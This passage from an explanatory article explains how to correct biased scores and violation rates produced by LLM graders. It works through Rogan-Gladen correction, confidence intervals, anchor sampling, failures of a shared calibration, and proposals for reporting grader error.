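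Correcting scores with a constant takes fewer anchor essays than fitting a line, because there is only one value to estimate. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, calibrating on 30 to 100 anchor essays removed most of the error that calibration could remove. During that audit, a provider cut off access to one model version, so a developer should save the grader's anchor scores in case nobody can reproduce them later. When a grader with compressed scores lacks information, adding a second predictor may help more than any rescaling, as essay length did for Rangel and Davalos.

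### Correcting rates

A rate needs a different correction, because its offset depends on how common violations are. Sensitivity is the share of violations that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of safe transcripts that it passes. Solving the earlier formula for reported rates gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists have used this estimator since Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to automated graders. The lenient grader from the balanced sample has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 1. If it flags 12% of a new batch, the estimated true rate is (0.12 + 1 − 1)/(0.6 + 1 − 1) = 20%. In a batch of 100 transcripts, it would have flagged 12 violations and missed an estimated eight.

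Subtracting the offset would have failed here. On the balanced anchors, people flagged 50% and the grader flagged 30%, a difference of 20 points. Adding 20 points to the new batch's 12% gives 32%, which is far too high because the grader misses fewer violations when a batch contains fewer. Prediction-powered inference, a popular family of methods, uses this kind of subtraction, and it works if the anchors are a random sample of the batch. Such a sample would show a difference of about eight points here, giving the correct rate of about 20%. Old anchors, or anchors with extra violations, require the rate correction. Lee and colleagues compared five estimators in simulations with a true rate of 50% and anchor sets with rates from 25% to 75%, and only their own estimator remained unbiased throughout.

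The correction also has to allow for uncertainty in the two error rates. For n graded items, with m₁ violations and m₀ safe items among the anchors, the variance of the corrected rate x is approximately

[y(1 − y)/n + (1 − x)²·spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + x²·sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²,

where y is the observed rate. Lee and colleagues adjust this formula slightly for small samples. If the lenient grader labels 1,000 transcripts and its error rates come from the 100 balanced anchors, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 11% to 26%. Ten times as many anchors would narrow it to 16% to 24%. The usual interval around the uncorrected rate is 10% to 14%, which is narrower but doesn't include the true rate of 20%.

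Lee and colleagues tested the method with a simulated grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. This grader overstates accuracies below 75% and understates those above. With 1,000 graded answers and 200 anchors, the uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time at all 21 accuracies they tried.

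They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often each of six models beats its opponents, with GPT-4.1 mini as the grader and a tenth of the votes as anchors. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models, and the intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

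Lee and colleagues suggest that about 200 anchors can narrow the interval to less than 10 points. Their example is unusually easy because the corrected rate is exactly zero and the interval can't extend below it. Their formula gives a width of about 18 points for the same simulated grader with 200 anchors and a true accuracy of 50%, even if the grader labels an unlimited number of answers.

A developer can get a more precise estimate from the same number of anchors by choosing how many are positives and how many are negatives. When the grader's reported rate is low, most of the uncertainty comes from false positives, so most anchors should be negatives. A small pilot sample is enough to estimate the best split.

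Sometimes it is better to skip the grader and have the people who label the anchors label a random sample of the batch instead, then estimate the rate from that sample. Lee and colleagues show that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, the corrected grader can be more precise than this human-only estimate only if both exceed about 85%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena met the more general version of this condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

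For items with more than two possible labels, Lee and colleagues replace the two error rates with a confusion matrix and invert it. This fails for a grader like B, which treats 1s and 2s identically. Its matrix has no inverse, and no calculation can recover how many 1s and 2s there were.

The graders in Singapore were poor candidates for individual correction. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was about 0.2 for a typical grader, and the correction divides by this value, which multiplies every error in the observed rate by five. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, far more than the others, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest rate of any grader. It would still have been easier to correct, because its value was 0.37.

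AICET instead combined the graders. A majority vote reduced the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback only from 17.6% to 14.8%, because most graders were similarly lenient. Rejecting feedback when at least four of the 14 graders objected reduced this error to 2.8%. A regression that estimates each grader's two error rates reduced it to 1.2%, but used human labels for five models' feedback, which took about 200 hours to produce. Only six models' feedback had human labels, so the 1.2% is based on few test cases.

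### When a correction fails

A correction relies on the grader making the same errors on new items as on the anchors. Suppose two systems both have a true violation rate of 20%, and the grader never flags a safe transcript. It catches 60% of the first system's violations and 80% of the second's, perhaps because the second system's are more blatant. The measured violation rates are therefore 12% and 16%. If a developer measured sensitivity only on the first system and uses 0.6 for both, the corrected rates are 20% and 27%, which widens the false gap from four points to nearly seven.

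*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing one calibration across models by default. It recommends estimating sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 for each model and reporting the difference between models with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, a shared calibration isn't defensible. Passing this test is weak reassurance when there are few anchors, because the interval will include zero even if the difference is large. New tasks and new versions of the grader raise the same problem, so both require new grades on the anchors. A new task usually requires new anchors too.

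Correcting the overall rate also doesn't fix individual verdicts. In the example with a true rate of 20%, the grader flags 12 transcripts in 100 and passes 88, of which eight are violations. The correction accounts for those eight violations but doesn't identify them. A team that must act on each violation still needs either a better grader or people to review the unflagged transcripts.

### What reporting proposals require

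Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, offer 45 questions for anyone who uses an automated grader, covering the purpose of the evaluation, the criteria, the prompt, the model version and possible harms. Several questions bear on bias, including which metrics and baselines the developer used, whether the report breaks down the results, whether anyone tested the scores' validity, and how the developer will maintain the grader. None covers signed error or the two error rates. A developer could answer the metrics question with only a correlation, which the accompanying text describes as a popular method.

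*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) proposes a datasheet for graders that choose between two answers. It records how often the grader prefers one of two empty or identical answers, a rate the paper calls dark current after the signal a light sensor gives in the dark. It also records how often the grader prefers one of two equally good answers, whether that preference follows the answer or its position, and how large a difference in quality must be for the grader to detect it.

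| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers one of two empty or identical answers | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Prefers one of two equally good answers | 100% | 99% | 26% |
| Pairs where it chose the same position in both orders | 97% | 53% | 8% |
| Pairs where it chose the same answer in both orders | 3% | 45% | 0% |

The datasheet also reports that when the prompt told Qwen2.5 32B to declare ties more readily, the model no longer preferred either of two equally good answers. But in comparisons with the smallest real difference, it identified the better answer only 50% of the time, down from 94%, and called the rest ties. Usami and colleagues conclude that prompting moves the point at which a grader declares a preference, without improving its ability to detect small differences.

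Usami and colleagues built answers of known quality by adding required elements one at a time, without using human scores. This is an easy way to find position bias, but the datasheet therefore contains no signed error and doesn't apply to graders that give scores on a scale.

The checklist in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* comes closest to requiring developers to report the signed error. It covers whether a published rate is corrected, which estimator the developer used, the number of anchors, and both error rates with confidence intervals. With the error rates and the share of violations h̄ among the anchors, a reader can calculate the signed error as (1 − specificity)·(1 − h̄) − (1 − sensitivity)·h̄. However, the checklist applies only to yes/no labels.

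None of the three proposals requires a signed error for scores on a scale. Educational testing has had such a requirement since 2012. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* explains that educational testing frameworks treat an automated grader as another rater and require its developers to show its severity and fairness as well as its agreement with people.
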